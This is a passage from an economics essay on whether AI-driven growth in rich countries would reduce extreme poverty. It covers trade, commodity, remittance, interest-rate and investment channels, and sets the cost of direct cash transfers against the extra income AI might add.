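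| Chaar and colleagues | Analysis of industries and barriers to adoption | Low- and lower-middle-income countries, next decade | Smaller gains likely than in rich countries |
| World Bank | Growth scenarios | World, 2026–39 | 0.6, 1 or 1.9 points a year, equal in all groups by assumption |

The World Bank's scenarios look the most favourable to poor countries only because the Bank assumed equal gains everywhere. Its economists call that assumption "especially optimistic" for developing economies.

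The other results differ mainly because economists make different guesses about adoption. In Filippucci and colleagues' model, the gains would be about 50 per cent larger on average if AI spread as fast as mobile phones did, and about 40 per cent smaller if it spread as slowly as electricity. *Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025), a World Trade Organization study, addresses this uncertainty with four scenarios that differ in how far less-prepared economies catch up. The studies also measure different things, so a one-year difference between industries need not match a ten-year gain in income.

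All of these boosts are small compared with how much the incomes of the extreme poor would have to rise to escape extreme poverty. Suppose AI adds 0.6 points a year to growth in GDP per person in a poor country. Ravallion found that household incomes typically grow at about three-quarters of the rate of GDP. If the incomes of the poorest grow at the same rate as everyone else's, the AI boost alone would take 96 years to raise someone from $1.95 a day to $3.00. Half the boost would take about 190 years, and even 1.9 points a year would take 30 years.

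### Cheaper imports

AI can raise incomes in a country that doesn't use it by making foreign goods cheaper. But it may also lower the prices of what the country sells. When exports and imports are equal in value, the effect is roughly

change in real income = change in output + m × (change in export prices − change in import prices),

where m is imports as a share of GDP. Take a country with m at 30 per cent, and suppose that AI abroad lowers its import prices by 5 per cent and its export prices by 2 per cent. Real income rises by 0.9 per cent. If export prices fall by 6 per cent instead, real income falls by 0.3 per cent, even though everything in the shops from abroad is cheaper.

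In Filippucci and colleagues' model, cheaper imports account for up to half of the total gain in the OECD's Latin American and Central and Eastern European members. The economists also ran the model with one country not using AI while all others did, to see how much a country could gain from imports alone. That country gained only moderately, because its exporters lost sales to cheaper competitors. The losses were largest for countries that sell knowledge-intensive services, where AI lowers prices most.

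By this logic, AI threatens exporters of tea, tobacco or copper less than exporters of accounting services, at least until robots improve. But poor households spend most of their money on food and buy little of what AI makes cheaper. If a family spends 3 per cent of its budget on things that AI makes a fifth cheaper, its real income rises by 0.6 per cent. A rich family that spends 30 per cent of its budget on such things gains 6 per cent.

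Imports may also spread know-how, because a firm that buys software or machinery from a company that uses AI may learn to use AI itself. When Filippucci and colleagues assume that firms learn a lot this way, the productivity gains from AI triple in some Latin American countries and are 30 to 40 per cent larger in several Central and Eastern European ones. The effect is usually small elsewhere. These Latin American and European countries trade heavily with the United States or Western Europe, while most low-income countries have much weaker ties to either.

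AI may do more for poor countries through inventions than through cheaper services. Tadepalli gives the example of crop research, which today concentrates on American crops and growing conditions because research on poor countries' crops is rarely profitable. If AI made it much cheaper to breed and test new varieties, that research could become worthwhile. The Green Revolution's seeds show how large the gains could be, but none of the estimates in the table includes gains from such inventions. Someone would still have to pay for the research and let farmers copy the seeds.

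### Minerals and other exports

Faster growth in rich countries should raise demand for what poor countries sell, as China's boom did in the 2000s. AI could have a similar effect, because data centres and power lines need copper and batteries need cobalt. Most cobalt comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo. If office work becomes cheap while metals stay scarce, a growing share of the world's spending could go to metals. That would favour a copper exporter such as Zambia over a country that exports call-centre services.

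The effect on demand for metal would depend on the kind of growth. Building cities and factories, as China did during its boom, takes far more metal per dollar of output than producing software. An AI boom confined to office work would need metal mainly for data centres and power supply, while one that filled factories with robots would need much more.

Higher mineral prices also help poor people only if someone passes the money on. In a hypothetical country, income per person is $600 a year, and mineral exports are worth a fifth of that, or $120. If mineral prices rise by a quarter, the country earns another $30 per person. If foreign mining companies kept half of this and the government collected the rest and shared it equally, each person would receive $15 a year, or 4 cents a day. Without such payments, most people might receive nothing, because modern mines employ few workers. Equatorial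 Guinea's oil boom followed this pattern.

Poor countries that import fuel and fertiliser could lose from the same boom. Georgieva has already blamed AI investment for raising energy prices, which make food more expensive. A landless labourer in a country with no minerals would pay more for food and get none of the income from mineral exports.

### Remittances

The World Bank estimates that migrants sent about $685 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2024, more than three times official aid. This money goes directly to families, so they don't depend on a government to share it.

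How AI affects remittances depends on which jobs it replaces. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 per cent lower in 2030 than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other jobs are 34 per cent higher. If a builder and a software engineer each send home a fixed share of their pay, worth $100 a month without AI, the builder would send $134 and the engineer $88.50. Many migrants from poor countries do manual or care work, so higher wages in those jobs could help their families. Robots would reverse this gain if they later took over manual work too.

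The poorest families would receive little of the money either way. Moving to a rich country is expensive, and most migrants from Sub-Saharan Africa go to other countries in the region, where an American boom would affect wages much less. Rich countries with unemployment near 12 per cent, as in the extreme scenario, might also admit fewer migrants.

### Capital drawn towards rich countries

AI could also take money out of poor countries if data centres and robots earn high returns in the United States, as in Alonso and colleagues' model of robots and wages. Korinek and colleagues also find that the return on capital rises in the short run, because an economy cannot build machines fast enough to meet demand.

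Higher returns on investment in rich countries mean higher interest rates for all borrowers. Tadepalli warns that this could push poor countries' governments into default within a few years, although he describes his explanation as rough. Suppose a government owes 60 per cent of GDP and replaces its old loans with new ones at an interest rate 2 percentage points higher. Its yearly interest bill rises by 1.2 per cent of GDP. If it collects 15 per cent of GDP in taxes, the increase takes 8 per cent of its tax revenue away from uses such as clinics and schools. If AI raised growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, it would take 12 years to add 1.2 per cent to GDP.

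This has some precedent. Ghana and Sri Lanka both defaulted in 2022, when American interest rates rose steeply, though both had serious problems of their own. The poorest governments are partly protected because they borrow much of their money at low rates from the World Bank and similar lenders. Countries that have recently begun to borrow from private investors are more exposed to rising rates.

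Of the channels in this section, this one could act first, since interest rates can rise before AI has raised anyone's productivity.

### Buying the machines

In *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, Latham-Proença (2026) assumes that AI and robots eventually drive growth in rich countries. Latham-Proença reasons that whoever owns the robots will get rich, and so thinks poor countries should acquire as many AI-equipped machines as they can.

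He describes the starting position as close to hopeless. Countries that caught up used exports to earn dollars for foreign equipment, bring local firms into contact with demanding customers, and give those firms a larger market than the one at home. If automated factories abroad undercut cheap labour, poor countries lose all of this just as borrowing gets more expensive. They could then be trapped, with firms investing too little, falling behind in technology, producing too little, and so having even less to invest the next year. People would still have chatbots and better medicines, but most would remain in badly paid work with few machines. The very rich could avoid the trap by investing abroad.

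To escape the trap, Latham-Proença recommends that governments find out what stops particular firms from buying better machines and remove that obstacle. It might be a lack of credit in one country and a lack of electricity in another. Once some firms invest and earn more, their profits can pay for further investment. Tadepalli favours the same strategy and compares it with East Asia, where governments once made people save at very low interest rates so that industry could borrow cheaply.

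A government with heavy debts may not be able to afford this. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) argues that many developing countries have little room in their budgets for costly industrial policies, and that governments often measure the full cost badly. It recommends improving governance and business conditions so that firms can use existing AI. The two proposals overlap, since reliable power and working credit markets would help firms under either, but they conflict over whether governments should subsidise machines.

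Latham-Proença doesn't want poor countries to rely on sending workers abroad or on a national fund that owns shares in AI companies. But a share in a robot maker is also a claim on robots. Shares bring in dividends, while machines at home also produce food, houses and roads, but shares are easier to buy and don't need a working power grid. Poor countries have little money for either, and they own far less than the fifth or so of AI rents they would need to keep pace if wages converged.

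The poorest people wouldn't automatically gain from either strategy. A landowner with a self-driving tractor may hire fewer labourers, and a government that holds down interest rates on savings is in effect taxing savers.

### What it would cost to send cash

Rich countries could instead send money directly to the extreme poor. Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025), in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, estimated that reducing the poverty rate to 1 per cent in 23 countries would cost $170 billion a year. Extending the estimate to the whole world gives a cost of roughly $318 billion a year, or about 0.3 per cent of global GDP, according to Stanford's business school.

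*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (September 2026 version) covers 34 countries with 76 per cent of the world's poor. It puts the cost at $211 billion a year in those countries and $304 billion worldwide, or 0.28 per cent of world GDP. These figures use an older poverty line of $2.15 a day in 2017 prices. With the $3.00 line, the cost in the 34 countries is 64 per cent higher. If the same increase applies elsewhere, the worldwide cost is about $500 billion a year.

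If governments knew exactly how far each household was below the line, they could pay only the difference, and the cost would be a quarter as large. But household surveys typically cover between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of a country's people. For everyone else, officials have to guess from things they can check, such as what a house is made of. The economists use the surveys to learn how consumption varies among households that look alike, and choose the payments that shrink the total shortfall most cheaply. The rule works out as

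payment = z − q(x), or nothing if q(x) is above z,

where z is the poverty line and q(x) is a very low level of consumption, which only a few per cent of households with characteristics x fall below.

Suppose that 2 per cent of households with mud floors and no phone live on less than $0.90 a day per person. If the programme accepts that 2 per cent of these households will stay below the poverty line of $2.15, it pays all of them $1.25 a day per person, enough to raise someone on $0.90 to the line. A household already living on $2.50 per person receives the same payment, because officials can't tell it from the others. Such overpayments explain why the programme costs four times as much as the shortfall it removes.

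Targeting transfers to the poor costs 19 per cent as much as a universal basic income set at the poverty line. Simpler versions cost 39 per cent more if each household gets either nothing or one fixed amount, and 45 per cent more if officials can choose recipients only by location. In some of the poorest countries, paying everyone costs little more than targeting because so many people are poor.

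The estimate treats $1 given to a household as $1 of extra income, and leaves out any effect on prices, wages or local business. Recent studies have found that cash transfers can expand the local economy considerably, so the true cost might be lower. The money would have to come on top of existing aid, and it would have to be paid every year because the transfers raise people's consumption without necessarily raising what they earn. Running the programme would cost little by comparison, but war and weak government, which are common where the extreme poor live, are harder problems.

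### How the cost compares with AI growth

The $304 billion is 0.47 per cent of the OECD countries' GDP, so their GDP is about $65 trillion a year. One extra percentage point of growth would add about $650 billion in the first year, roughly twice the cost at the older poverty line and 1.3 times the cost at $3.00. If growth stayed a point higher, the extra income would increase each year. The table uses a baseline growth rate of 2 per cent a year and a cost of $500 billion.

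| Extra growth from AI | Extra OECD income in the first year | Extra OECD income in the tenth year | Cost of transfers as a share of the tenth-year extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $65 billion | $0.8 trillion | 64% |
| 0.5 points | $325 billion | $4 trillion | 13% |
| 1 point | $650 billion | $8.1 trillion | 6% |
| 2.5 points | $1.6 trillion | $21.7 trillion | 2% |

The last row corresponds to growth of 4.5 per cent, in the middle of Moll and Imas's range. On those numbers, rich countries could pay for the transfers after ten years with 2 per cent of the income AI had added. The transfers would help the extreme poor far more than the market channels, which might take decades to raise their incomes as much.

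Rich countries can already afford to end extreme poverty. Doing so through transfers, at the $3.00 line, would cost them less than 0.8 per cent of GDP. Brookings notes that the $170 billion for the original 23 countries comes to less than $500 per person, and puts the worldwide cost at 14 per cent of the wealth billionaires gained in 2025. Extra growth from AI would make the transfers easier to afford, but cost isn't the main reason rich countries don't make them.

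### Whether rich countries would pay

Aid has not kept up with rich countries' incomes. It was 0.25 per cent of their national income in 2003, and a United Nations project asked them to raise it to 0.54 per cent by 2015. In 2024 it was 0.33 per cent.

The OECD reported that aid from its main donor countries fell by about 7 per cent in real terms in 2024, to $212 billion. In mid-2025 it projected a further drop of 9 to 17 per cent for that year, and steeper cuts for Sub-Saharan Africa. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025, and Britain decided to reduce its aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027. These cuts came while AI investment was booming in the United States.

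GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, reported in 2023 that aid had passed $200 billion the year before and that less than 5 per cent of it was cash. Cash aid was therefore under $10 billion and would have to grow at least thirtyfold to reach $304 billion. Turning all existing aid into cash would still fall short, and it would take money away from vaccines and refugees.

According to *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, Homi Kharas and co-authors have suggested transferring wealth to poor people instead of paying them a yearly income. A large enough transfer could produce a lasting income, but it would need much more money at the start. At a return of 5 per cent, for example, $10 trillion of assets would be needed to yield $500 billion a year.

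Proposals to share the gains from AI specifically are less developed. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. They had in mind a single company's profits above about 1 per cent of world output, which is now more than $1 trillion a year. A pledge with that threshold would raise nothing if AI's profits were large but spread over enough firms that none reached it. Sam Altman's idea of giving everyone on Earth an allowance of AI use would reach the poor only if they could use or sell it, and a family without electricity would probably need to sell it.

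Poor countries can also tax foreign AI companies on their local sales, as Kenya and Nigeria already tax foreign digital businesses. They need no one else's consent to do this, but the tax raises little where few people can afford AI services. If sales were $2 per person a year, a 10 per cent tax would raise 20 cents per person. Larger sums would have to come from the profits AI companies make in rich countries, and the governments of those countries decide who can tax those profits.
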